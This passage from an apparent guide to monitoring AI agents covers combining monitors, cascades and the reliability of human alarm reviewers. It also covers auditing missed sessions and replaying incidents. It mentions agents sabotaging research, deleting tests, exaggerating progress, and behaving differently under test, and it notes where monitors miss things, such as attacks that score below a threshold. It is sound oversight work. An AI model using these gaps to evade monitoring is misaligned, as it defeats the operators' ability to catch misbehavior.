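### When the monitors make the same mistakes

Two monitors rarely make independent mistakes. If the second flags 5% of ordinary benign sessions but 40% of those the first wrongly flagged, about 400 false alarms a day remain. Precision is then 17%, compared with 62% if their mistakes were independent.

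Correlation between the two monitors affects precision much more than detection. Suppose an operator knows only that the second monitor catches 90% of all bad sessions and flags 5% of all benign ones. The share of bad sessions that both monitors flag must be between 80% and 90%. The number of benign sessions that both flag could be anywhere from zero to 999, so precision could range from about 7% to 100%. Testing the second monitor on the sessions that the first has flagged removes most of this uncertainty. One day's alarms include 999 benign sessions, enough to measure a false-alarm rate of 5% to within about 1.4 points.

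When both monitors have to agree, it helps if they catch the same bad sessions. If the second monitor catches 98% of the bad sessions that the first has flagged, overall detection is 88% instead of 81%. When either monitor can raise an alarm, the operator wants monitors that catch different bad sessions, because a second monitor adds nothing if it misses the same ones as the first.

Tehabsim and colleagues found an extreme case of shared misses. With Llama 3 and a 1% cap on false alarms, all four detectors that used internal signals missed every SAA jailbreak, so combining them would not have helped. A much simpler detector caught every one. It measures perplexity, or how unlikely each stretch of text is according to a language model, and the SAA suffixes look like gibberish. Its average detection rate over the twelve types was only 16%, and its mean AUROC was 0.595, barely better than chance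 and fourth of the five detectors. Adding it to the other four would have caught the SAA jailbreaks only if it could raise an alarm by itself, because none of the others would have agreed with it.

### Sending only the uncertain cases to a language model

Google DeepMind combined its probes with a language model in another way, using two thresholds on the probe's score. A prompt that scores below the lower threshold passes, and one that scores above the upper threshold counts as an attack. Only the prompts in between go to the language model, which makes the final decision. The language model can therefore catch attacks with intermediate probe scores, as well as dismiss false alarms.

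*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tested a probe that passes some prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, using requests for help with cyberattacks. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are wide. Another setting had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash increased the error, which suggests that the probe was more reliable than Flash on the prompts it classified with the most confidence.

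The simplest method is to set the two thresholds the same distance above and below the probe's usual one. Google DeepMind's developers got better results by choosing them separately, since a false alarm and a miss have different consequences. When attacks are rare, the upper threshold needs particular care because no one checks the alarms above it. In the running example, if 0.1% of benign sessions scored above it, they would add 100 false alarms a day, as many as there are bad sessions.

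The lower threshold is the weak point against a determined attacker, because a disguised attack that scores below it never reaches Flash. On prompts that hid an attack inside a story, the probe alone missed 42% and Flash alone missed 21%. An operator can reduce this risk by also sending Flash a small random sample of the low-scoring prompts.

### Systems with more than two stages

The internal monitoring system that OpenAI described in October 2026 has four automated layers, starting with activation probes and ending with an automated investigation, after which humans respond. Probes suit the layer with the most traffic because they take little compute to run.

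Four layers can be useful when misbehavior is very rare, as a calculation with made-up error rates shows. Suppose each layer catches 95% of the bad sessions it receives, flags 9.5% of the benign ones, and passes on only what it flags. Each layer is a weak monitor, with a likelihood ratio of 10, but if their errors are independent, the combined ratio is 10,000. At a base rate of 0.01%, 100,000 sessions contain ten bad ones, and the system would end with about eight true alarms and eight false ones.

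If four layers each caught 95% of the bad sessions they received, overall detection would be 81%. If each caught 90%, it would be 66%. It is also less plausible with each added layer that the layers' errors are independent, because the benign sessions that reach the fourth have already been wrongly flagged by the first three. The people who run such a system need to know how many bad sessions each layer receives and dismisses, which they can't work out from a single detection rate for the whole system.

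### Waiting for repeated signals

An operator can wait for the same monitor to flag more than one step instead of adding another monitor. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step, 4.9% of benign sessions with 50 independent steps have at least one flagged step, but only 0.12% have two or more.

How much waiting for a second flag reduces detection depends on how often a misbehaving agent repeats itself. If a bad session contains five bad steps and the monitor catches each with 50% probability, it flags at least one in 97% of such sessions and at least two in 81%. If a session contains only one bad step, as in the running example, waiting for a second flag would miss nearly all the misbehavior. False alarms can also repeat, since a benign security test may produce suspicious-looking commands from start to finish. The operator should therefore measure the rate of repeated flags on real sessions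 instead of calculating it from the rate per step.

The same policy can work across one user's sessions. Suppose each of the service's 10,000 users runs ten benign sessions a day. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per session, about 956 users would get at least one flag, but only about 43 would get two or more. If two heavy users were responsible for all 100 bad sessions, both would stand out immediately. A user with one bad session and nine benign ones would get two flags only about 8% of the time.

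Waiting for more evidence also delays the response. Schirmer and colleagues compared simple thresholds, which raise an alarm at the first step with a bad enough score, with monitors that accumulate evidence over several steps. On mathematical problems, the accumulating monitors detected more wrong solutions, but much later than the simple thresholds, which raised their alarms about halfway through a solution.

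A high detection rate is of little use if the alarm comes too late to act on. In tests by Huang and colleagues, one older method detected every failed run on three of the four benchmarks, but on average only 4% to 8% of the run remained when it raised the alarm. *PrefixGuard* detected fewer failures on some benchmarks but raised the alarm earlier, with 15% to 39% of the run remaining, averaged over all failed runs.

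An operator can wait for confirmation without leaving the agent unchecked. The first flag could send the session to a more expensive monitor, and a second could pause the session. One flag should be enough for the service to hold an irreversible action, such as deleting a production database, until someone has checked it.

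## Keeping the people who review alarms reliable

If a reviewer dismisses a true alarm, the misbehavior goes unnoticed just as if the monitor had missed it. The monitor and its reviewers together catch a share *d* × *r* of the bad sessions, where *d* is the monitor's detection rate and *r* is the share of true alarms that reviewers confirm. In the running example, the monitor flags 90 of each day's 100 bad sessions. If reviewers confirm 70% of those, the service catches 63.

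Low precision can therefore reduce detection in two ways. An operator who raises the threshold to reduce false alarms also loses some true ones. If the threshold stays the same, reviewers who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss true ones. The table compares the usual threshold with a stricter one that produces a tenth as many false alarms. The stricter threshold's detection rate and both confirmation rates are assumptions.

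| | Usual threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 90 | 75 |
| False alarms | 999 | 100 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 43% |
| Reviewing time, at half an hour per alarm | 545 hours | 88 hours |
| True alarms that reviewers confirm | 70% | 90% |
| Bad sessions caught | 63 | 67.5 |

The service catches more bad sessions at the stricter threshold, even though the monitor flags fewer of them. This happens whenever the reviewers' confirmation rate rises by more than a fifth, which here means from 70% to above 84%. The result also depends on how the monitor's scores are distributed. If they followed two bell curves of equal width, the monitor would flag about 70% of bad sessions at the stricter threshold instead of 75%, and the service would catch about 63 bad sessions at either threshold. The stricter threshold would still save about 460 hours of reviewing a day.

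The operator therefore needs to know how much reviewers improve when fewer alarms are false. Studies of hospitals, computer security teams and laboratory volunteers offer some evidence.

### Alarm fatigue

People respond less to alarms when most of them are false, which is called alarm fatigue. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm in five intensive care units for 31 days. The 461 patients' monitors averaged 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false, close to the 91.7% in the running example.

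Many of the true alarms didn't call for treatment either. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially dangerous heart rhythm, only 12 were for episodes that lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. These counts exclude one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode.

These figures describe the alarms, not how nurses responded to them. As an example of the response, Drew and colleagues cite a patient's death in 2010. The patient's monitor had raised several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody on the unit recalled hearing, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. But one death can't show how quickly responses decline as false alarms increase. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that evidence on the strength of this relationship is lacking and that researchers don't agree on how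 to measure alarm fatigue.

Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks, have a similar problem. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in such centres and interviewed 21. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often raise false alarms and two disagreed. The 99% in the title is one interviewee's estimate.

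Most of the alarms behind that estimate were what another interviewee called "benign triggers". The tool had correctly detected what it was designed to detect, but the activity was legitimate. For example, one company sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and each sale set off an alarm for a database attack that uses the same words. An earlier study had found that analysts don't consider false positives a major problem, and different definitions of "false" may explain part of the disagreement.

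Benign behavior can also set off a misbehavior monitor, as when an agent deletes a test because the user asked it to. When reviewers record these alarms separately from plain errors, the developer can see which false alarms would disappear if the monitor could read the user's request.

Alahmadi and colleagues also describe the 2013 theft of credit card data from the retailer Target. A new detection tool raised an alarm about the attackers' software, and a team in Bangalore passed it on to a team in Minneapolis, which took no action. They suggest that the Minneapolis team may have doubted the alarm, so this may be a case of reviewers failing to act on a correct alarm.

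Reviewers can also confirm false alarms. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees' decisions were correct 83% of the time, but they could rarely justify them correctly. If the example's reviewers were right about 83% of true alarms and 83% of false ones, they would confirm about 75 bad sessions and 170 benign ones each day. Fewer than a third of the confirmed cases would be bad sessions. An operator who divided the 245 confirmed alarms by the monitor's detection rate would estimate a base rate of 0.27%, nearly three times the true one.

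### Responding to alarms and relying on silence

*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) measured how people's responses to alarms change with the alarms' precision. The researchers gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, a habit called probability matching. The rest responded either to all the alarms or to none.

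Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell which alarms are true. If reviewers opened a random 8.3% of the example's 1,089 alarms, they would read about 90 and find only seven or eight of the 90 bad sessions. If an alarm with an 8.3% chance of being true is worth half an hour, reviewers should read every alarm. This calculation extrapolates far below the lowest precision in the experiment, and reviewers whose whole job is to read alarms have no competing task. They are more likely to skim alarms than to ignore them, which could still lower the share they confirm.

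*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes compliance, acting when a warning sounds, from reliance, taking no precautions when it doesn't. Compliance should depend on precision, and reliance on the share of unflagged cases that are benign.

When misbehavior is rare, almost any monitor seems to deserve reliance. In the running example, only about one unflagged session in 9,900 is bad, but even if the monitor never raised an alarm, only one in 1,000 would be. A team could easily take the low rate as evidence that the monitor works and let its agents delete files without approval. Poor compliance leaves a record, because someone can check the dismissed alarms later, but too much reliance may go unnoticed until an agent does serious damage.

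### The 70% rule

In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined the results of 16 studies and estimated that an automated aid has to be about 70% reliable to be useful. Below that, people tended to do worse with the aid than without it. An operator might conclude that a monitor with a precision of 8.3% is worse than having no monitor.

However, "reliability" in this estimate means accuracy, which counts every case in which the aid correctly raises no alarm. When misbehavior is rare, a program that never raises an alarm would easily exceed 70% accuracy, so an operator can't use the 70% rule to judge whether a monitor is useful.

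Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration with 12 studies and a more precise measure of performance. They put the cut-off at 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 72%. They found no reliable relationship between an aid's precision and its benefit. In one visual search experiment, an aid with only 23% precision improved performance considerably.

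The evidence for a cut-off is also thin. Only two of the 12 studies found any harm, and both came from the same research group. Bartlett and McCarley's *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* provides some independent support. People in their experiment were better at telling signals from noise with an aid that was 85% or 96% reliable, but not with one that was 60% reliable.

Rein and colleagues wanted to find the cut-off for a tool that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft may come too close. The tool passed easily when they counted the cases where aircraft stayed apart and it correctly gave no warning, but failed when they excluded those cases. The measured reliability of a misbehavior monitor likewise depends on how many easy benign sessions the operator counts.

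The type of error may matter more than overall reliability. In one of the two studies that found harm, students did a flying task with one of two aids, both 60% reliable. The first caught every problem but raised a false alarm in 80% of normal cases, and it worsened performance by more than two standard deviations on both measures that Rein and colleagues included. The second raised no false alarms but caught only 20% of problems, and it had no statistically significant effect on either measure.

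### Missing rare targets

Rarity can make people miss targets even when no monitor is involved. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues drew attention to this low-prevalence effect in 2005 with visual search experiments. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which people's miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did.

The relevant rate for a reviewer of alarms is the share of bad sessions in the queue. In the running example that is 8.3%, well above the 0.1% in all traffic but low enough for the effect to occur. Auditing unflagged sessions is much harder, because bad ones are far rarer there.

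Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications between searches in which 1% to 30% of trials had a target and searches in which 40% to 60% did. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before they reported one, a shift that averaged 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably. Professional screeners and radiologists did not differ reliably from novices.

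The average shift is probably overestimated, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, a sign of publication bias. Caruso and colleagues also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria. But they predict that nearly all future studies will find a shift in the same direction, so the effect has replicated well, at least in visual search. Its size may not carry over to reading an agent's transcript, which is a different task.

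Reviewers are partly right to confirm fewer alarms when bad sessions are rare, because an ambiguous session is then less likely to be bad. Operators correct a monitor's scores for the base rate for the same reason. Confirming fewer alarms becomes a problem when missing a bad session is much worse than wrongly confirming a harmless one, because reviewers should then confirm sessions they think are unlikely to be bad. Reviewers also count the base rate twice if they discount an already corrected score because most alarms are false.

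A different explanation is that people stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to wandering attention. If they are right, regular breaks might help more than telling reviewers to be less strict.

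### Widening the category

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) found that when blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, people saw neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical requests became rare, they judged innocuous ones unethical. This happened even when the researchers warned people about the effect and paid them to resist it.

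If reviewers of a monitor's alarms did the same, they might begin to count exaggerated progress reports as misbehavior once flagrant sabotage became rare, which could hide a real improvement. Suppose the number of bad sessions in the example falls from 100 to 50 a day, so the monitor raises 45 true alarms instead of 90. If reviewers who used to judge every alarm correctly now also confirm 4.5% of the false alarms, they still report 90 cases a day.

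Reviewers confirm too few cases under the low-prevalence effect and too many under category widening. Feedback seems to determine which effect is stronger. People who learn after each decision whether they were right are repeatedly reminded that targets are rare, and they become stricter about what they count as one. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, this shift was nearly one standard deviation larger with such feedback than with none. Without feedback, people may start to doubt their definition of the target and widen it.

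Category widening has replicated less consistently than the low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues describe further experiments that reproduced the widening in simple classification tasks without feedback. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, reports that people became stricter with feedback, but that the widening without feedback was weak and not statistically significant. When people looked for cancerous blood cells or road hazards, withholding feedback removed the shift towards strictness but did not reliably cause widening. A researcher has nominated the original experiments for replication through the FORRT project.

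Reviewers who rarely learn whether they were right may widen their definition of misbehavior, while those whose supervisor corrects each decision may apply it too strictly, and an operator can't assume that the two effects cancel out. To check whether reviewers' standards have moved, the operator can mix the same set of old sessions into their work every few months without telling them which ones are old. A written definition with examples of borderline cases may also help, but instructions alone probably won't be enough, because warnings and payment didn't stop people from widening their definitions in Levari and colleagues' experiments.

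### Adding known bad cases to the queue

The remedy with the most direct evidence is to add known bad cases to the queue, so that reviewers see misbehavior more often. Airports already do something similar by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on students who looked for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary trials. The researchers added 50 trials with feedback. Some students got these in a single block, with a T in half of them. The others got them spread through the ordinary trials, with a T in all of them. Both groups found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials without raising more false alarms.

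In a later experiment with two kinds of target, added cases raised the detection rate from 68.0% to 75.6%. If the example's reviewers improved by the same amount, from 70% to 77.6%, the service would catch about 70 bad sessions a day instead of 63.

When every added case contained one kind of target, people got better at finding that kind but not the other. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at items resembling the target they had seen most often in the added cases, and did not search more thoroughly. Adding staged reward hacking to a review queue may therefore do little to help reviewers recognise sabotage.

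Other studies of added cases are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments by Wolfe and colleagues in which the only remedy that helped was bursts of frequent targets with feedback, but these bursts also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that added cases were no better than having two people screen each image.

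The method also takes a lot of reviewing time when precision is low. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, mixing 50 added targets into the ordinary trials raised the overall share of targets from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% in the example's queue, the operator would have to add about 243 bad sessions a day, which would take more than 120 hours to review. At the stricter threshold, the share of true alarms is already 43%, so none would be needed to reach 25%. Adding a smaller number could still be worthwhile, because the added sessions also show how many bad sessions reviewers miss.

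### Slower reviews and second readers

Becker and colleagues list several remedies that failed to remove the low-prevalence effect, including making people wait before they answer, showing them which parts of an image they haven't looked at, and recording them on video. Operators therefore have little reason to expect much from a minimum reading time or closer supervision.

The evidence on having two people review each case is mixed. If two reviewers each confirmed 70% of true alarms, made independent mistakes, and either could confirm a case, together they would confirm 91%. The example service would then catch about 82 bad sessions a day, but reviewing would take 1,089 hours instead of 545. The real gain would be smaller, because two reviewers who both find a session confusing will probably make the same mistake. Two reviewers would also confirm more benign sessions than one.

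### Ranking and grouping alarms

If reviewers can't read every alarm, they can find many more true ones by starting with the highest scores. Ten people can read about 160 alarms a day. If they chose at random from the example's 1,089, they would read about 13 true ones. If they started with the highest scores, and the top 60 alarms contained 50 true ones, as at the strictest threshold considered earlier, they would read those 50 and about four more among the next 100. Six of the people Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed named prioritisation as a strength of their alarm systems, though that doesn't show that it helped them catch more attacks.

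Ranking works only if the scores are informative, and reviewers may never reach the alarms near the bottom. Ranking can also worsen the low-prevalence effect for whoever reads those alarms, since only about 4% of the example's alarms outside the top 60 are true. The operator could mix some high-scoring sessions into every reviewer's queue instead of giving them all to one person.

Grouping is useful when a few sources produce most of the alarms. In the hospital study, one patient accounted for 45% of the heart-rhythm alarms that the nurse scientists checked. Another patient's monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days, partly because the patient's heart rate was usually just above the standard limit of 130 beats a minute. Drew and colleagues note that a nurse could have raised this patient's limit to 150.

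Some systems raise too many alarms for people to read individually. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 115 million alerts from one security centre over four years, about 79,000 a day. A misbehavior monitor could group alarms that have the same user, task and suspicious action, so that a reviewer can judge a routine security test once instead of 50 times. But an agent could misbehave during one of those tests, and a reviewer who dismisses the whole group would miss it. Reading a few random sessions from each group reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

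Reviewers also need to know about changes in the service. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a sudden rise in unusual network traffic. The analyst's team investigated and found that coworkers had installed a new security tool without telling them. Someone reviewing an agent's session should be able to see the user's request, the agent's permissions and any recent changes to its tools. This information could save time on benign triggers without raising the alarm threshold.

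### Testing reviewers at different base rates

An operator can measure how much a monitor's precision affects its reviewers by putting the same sessions, with known answers, into two queues, one in which 8% of the cases are bad and one in which about half are. Different reviewers work through each queue without knowing its mix. If those with the second queue confirm many more of the shared bad sessions, a stricter threshold or a second monitor that shortens the queue may increase the number of bad sessions caught. The operator should also compare verdicts on the shared benign sessions, in case reviewers with the second queue are only more willing to confirm any alarm.

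The same test works for a language model that reviews alarms. If the model judges each session in a fresh context, it can't learn from earlier cases that most alarms are false, so the mix of true and false alarms in the queue should make no difference unless the prompt describes it. When the model judges many sessions in one conversation, the earlier cases and its own verdicts on them could affect its later judgments.

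## Measuring what the monitor misses

If the base rate falls and the threshold stays the same, the monitor misses the same share of bad sessions, though fewer in total. If the operator then raises the threshold to restore precision, the monitor misses a larger share. The table lowers the base rate from 1% to 0.1%, the rate in the running example. The last row assumes that the scores of good and bad sessions follow two bell curves of equal width.

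| | Bad sessions a day | Missed | Share missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate 1%, usual threshold | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 47.6% |
| Base rate 0.1%, usual threshold | 100 | 10 | 10% | 8.3% |
| Base rate 0.1%, threshold raised to restore precision | 100 | 34 | 34% | 47.6% |

The higher threshold cuts false alarms from 999 a day to about 73, but it more than triples the misses. The monitor still misses only a third as many cases as at a base rate of 1%, so an operator who tracked the number of misses rather than the share of misbehavior missed would think the monitor had improved.

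The share of unflagged sessions that are benign is not a useful measure of detection either, because it falls only from 99.99% at the usual threshold to 99.97% at the higher one.

### Verification bias

If reviewers read only the alarms, the operator can't know the detection rate. In the example, reviewers would confirm the same 90 bad sessions a day whether the monitor had missed 10 or 900. The monitor flagged every bad session they know about, so its detection rate would appear to be 100%.

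Medical researchers call this verification bias. Patients who test positive are much more likely to have the definitive examination, so doctors seldom discover the cases the test missed. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found this bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes developed the usual correction for verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates it with 500 patients scanned for cancer. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among patients who have a biopsy, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. The correction applies the cancer rate in each group's biopsies to the whole group. That gives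 about 67 cancers among patients with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal ones, so the scan detects only 67 of 117, or 57%.

For a monitor, the correction is:

detection rate = *Ap* / (*Ap* + *Um*)

Here *A* is the number of alarms, *p* is the share of reviewed alarms that are true, *U* is the number of unflagged sessions, and *m* is the share of audited unflagged sessions that are bad. The formula works only if the sessions people review are typical of their group. If auditors read only unflagged sessions that users complained about, *m* will probably be too high and the detection rate will look too low. Choosing the sessions at random avoids this problem.

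*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the correction to three screening tests. An operator with three monitors would sort sessions into eight groups by which monitors flagged them, then review some sessions from each group, including the group with no flags.

### Auditing a random sample

The example monitor leaves 98,911 sessions unflagged each day, 10 of them bad. If auditors read a random 3,000 of these unflagged sessions, they have about a 74% chance of finding none of the bad ones. The table shows what the correction gives for different audit results.

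| Misses found in 3,000 sessions | Estimated misses a day | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 33 | 73% |
| 2 | 66 | 58% |

No possible result from a sample of 3,000 unflagged sessions would give the monitor's true detection rate of 90%. If the sample contains no misbehavior, then by the rule of three, up to 0.1% of unflagged sessions could still be bad, or about 99 misses a day. The monitor could then be catching as few as 90 of 189 bad sessions, or 48%. Reading the sample would take 1,500 hours at half an hour per session, and the operator still couldn't tell whether the monitor catches nearly all of the misbehavior or only half.

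If auditors found no misses in a sample of about 13,200 sessions, they could conclude that the detection rate is at least 80%. But if the monitor catches 90% of misbehavior, they would have only about a one in four chance of finding no misses, because they would expect one or two in a sample of that size. To estimate the number of misses to within about 50%, they would need to find around 15, which means reading about 150,000 sessions. That would take one person nearly 40 years. The operator can collect the sample over several months, but only if the monitor's detection rate stays about the same.

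The number of misses that auditors find matters more than the number of sessions they read. In Cronin and Vickers's cancer example, finding one missed cancer instead of two among the 40 biopsies would raise the corrected detection rate from 77% to 87%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated studies of 5,000 patients in which 10% had the definitive examination and the test's true AUROC was 0.75. The corrected AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.86 in the middle 95% of simulations.

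Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in published research. One study of a test for human papillomavirus found no misses and reported a detection rate of 100% after the correction. A single miss would have lowered the rate to 70%. The estimate from a study of heart scans was much more stable. That study found 32 misses and reported a rate of 65%, which would have been 68% with 25 misses and 62% with 40.

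### When auditors make mistakes

These calculations assume that auditors recognise every bad session they read. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), people audited complete records of AI safety research and estimated the probability that each contained sabotage. After 90 minutes, their AUROC was 0.59, only a little better than chance. At a cut-off of 54%, they flagged 51% of the sabotaged records and 31% of the benign ones. Lowering the cut-off to 30% raised these figures to 82% and 73%.

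If the example's auditors recognised only 51% of misses, a clean sample of 3,000 would be compatible with about 194 misses a day instead of 99, and the monitor's detection rate could be as low as 32%. But these auditors would almost never report a clean sample, because with a false-alarm rate of 31% they would flag about 930 of 3,000 benign sessions.

Sabotage of a research project is probably harder to recognise than a deleted test, so many audits will be more accurate than this. But even auditors who wrongly flag only one benign session in 1,000 would report about three false misses in the example's sample, which contains 0.3 real ones on average. Someone else should therefore check each apparent miss before the operator counts it.

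### Sampling by score

Auditors can find more misses by reading more of the sessions that scored just below the threshold. To keep the estimate unbiased, the operator uses inverse-probability weighting, recording each session's chance of selection and counting each miss found as one divided by that chance. Suppose eight of the example's ten daily misses are among the 2,000 highest-scoring unflagged sessions, and auditors split their 3,000 reviews evenly between those sessions and the rest, choosing at random within each group. Each of the 2,000 sessions then has a 75% chance of selection, so auditors would find about six of the eight misses on average and count each as 1/0.75, or about 1.33.

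| Unflagged sessions | Number | Misses | Audited | Chance of selection | Each miss counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the threshold | 2,000 | 8 | 1,500 | 75% | 1.3 |
| Lower scores | 96,911 | 2 | 1,500 | 1.5% | 65 |

The auditors would now expect to find about six misses instead of 0.3. In a typical audit, they would find six near the threshold and none among the lower scores. They would then estimate eight misses and a detection rate of 92%, close to the true 90%. The standard error of the estimated number of misses falls from about 18 to 11.

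Almost all of the remaining error comes from the lower-scoring sessions. The audit's estimate of the number of misses is right on average, but any one audit can be far off. Suppose a new kind of sabotage adds 48 misses a day, all with low scores, so that the true detection rate is 61%. The audit has a 46% chance of finding none of the low-scoring misses, and the estimated rate would then typically still be about 92%. If it finds one, that miss adds 65 to the estimated number of misses, and the estimated rate drops to about 55%.

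If an audit of 1,500 low-scoring sessions finds no misses, there could still be up to about 194 among all low-scoring sessions, while a random audit of 3,000 sessions that finds none would limit the total to 99. Sampling by score is therefore a poor choice for an operator who is mainly worried about misbehavior that the monitor scores as harmless, such as the suffix jailbreaks that one detector flagged less often than ordinary prompts. Using a different kind of monitor to choose part of the sample could help, because the two monitors may give low scores to different bad sessions. Every session also needs some chance of selection, or the estimate will leave out part of the traffic.

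*Needle in a Haystack* (2020), a paper on testing classifiers when one class is extremely rare, notes that researchers consider importance sampling more effective at reducing error than stratified sampling. Stratified sampling divides cases into groups, as above, while importance sampling can give each case its own chance of selection. Adaptive versions update these chances as labels come in. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines stratified and importance sampling. If the first misses an adaptive audit finds are all near the threshold, it could reduce its sampling of low-scoring cases too soon, so the operator should set a minimum chance of selection for every case.

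The operator must also divide labels between flagged and unflagged sessions. Neyman allocation, a standard rule, gives more labels to groups that are larger or more varied. To estimate the total number of bad sessions in the example, about 77% of the labels should go to unflagged sessions. To estimate the detection rate, about 97% should go to them, because the number of misses is much more uncertain than the number of true alarms.

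These shares depend on error rates that the operator may not know. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) uses a small pilot audit to estimate whether misses or false positives cause more of the error in a later statistical analysis, then allocates the next labels accordingly. In one synthetic test, misses caused 12% of that error. A pilot of 400 records included only four misses, and the estimate of their share was 45%, with an interval of 12% to 80%. With an audit of 1,500 records, which included 16 misses, the estimate was 21%. A pilot that finds only a few misses is therefore a weak basis for dividing the labels.

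### Replaying recorded incidents

An operator can also run the monitor on real past incidents and count how many it flags. In October 2026 OpenAI reported such a test of its multi-layer internal monitoring system. The system flagged 79.6% of the incidents as urgent and 91.4% for misalignment review. The share flagged as urgent ranged from 20.4% to 79.6%, depending on which model did the monitoring.

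The relevant detection rate depends on how quickly someone has to act. It is 91.4% if a later review is soon enough, and 79.6% if the operator has to stop the agent at once. With the weakest monitoring model, about four in five incidents would not have raised an urgent flag. An operator who replaces the monitoring model therefore can't assume that the detection rate will stay the same. Recorded incidents are useful because the operator can rerun the same cases after every change.

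These detection rates are probably too high for misbehavior in general, because an incident enters the record only if someone or something noticed it. Suppose an operator has 100 recorded incidents, of which the monitor originally found 60 and people found 40. If the monitor flags its own 60 again and 28 of the other 40, its overall rate is 88%, but its rate on the incidents that people found is only 70%. The operator should report the two groups separately. Even the 70% leaves out incidents that nobody noticed. If the developers adjusted the monitor after studying these incidents, its rate on them will also be higher than its rate on new ones.

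OpenAI also takes a random 5% sample of the sessions that its first layer passes, which can include misbehavior nobody has noticed. At the example service, the same policy would select about 4,950 sessions a day, with one miss every two days on average. Over a month, it would select about 148,000 sessions containing about 15 misses, enough to estimate the total number of misses to within about 50%.

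Staff could not read that many sessions, since one day's sample would take almost 2,500 hours. A more expensive monitor could read them and pass on the suspicious ones, but if it flagged 1% of benign sessions, staff would get about 100 false alarms for each miss in the sample. Each miss they confirmed would count as 20 in the estimate, which would still leave out any misbehavior that both monitors missed. The sample would also make repeated misbehavior harder to hide. After 14 bad sessions that all got past the first layer, a user would have about an even chance of having had at least one sampled.

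### Staged and seeded cases

Real incidents may be too few to give a precise detection rate, but developers can stage as many as they need. If the example monitor flags 90 of 100 staged cases, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 82% to 95%. A random audit would need far more sessions to match that precision. But the interval applies only to misbehavior like the staged cases.

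A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) discusses this problem in its section on fixed tests, along with whether the results hold outside them. It separately covers simulated deployment and the monitoring of internal deployment as ways to understand what models do during use. It also covers adversarial auditing, in which testers look for failures. Deployed traffic avoids the artificial setting of a test, but the operator doesn't know the correct label for each session.

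In seeding, the operator puts staged cases with known answers into live traffic without telling the reviewers, then checks how many lead to the right response. Unlike known bad cases added to the review queue, seeded cases test the monitor as well as its reviewers under real working conditions, and the operator can see which of the two missed more.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) similarly simulated an attack on two organisations at once, according to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026). At one, staff caught the first malicious program and disconnected the affected machines within 20 minutes. At the other, real alarms got lost among thousands of false ones, and nobody responded. The testers still took over the Windows network at both organisations, so early detection was not enough to stop the attack. An offline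 test of the detection software would not have shown how differently the two teams would respond.

Seeded cases can also distort estimates of the base rate. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that many of the roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts OpenAI announced in March 2026 came from deliberate internal tests, so fewer came from ordinary work. If the example service seeded 100 bad sessions a day and counted them by mistake, its estimated base rate would double.

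### Comparing alarms with independent reports

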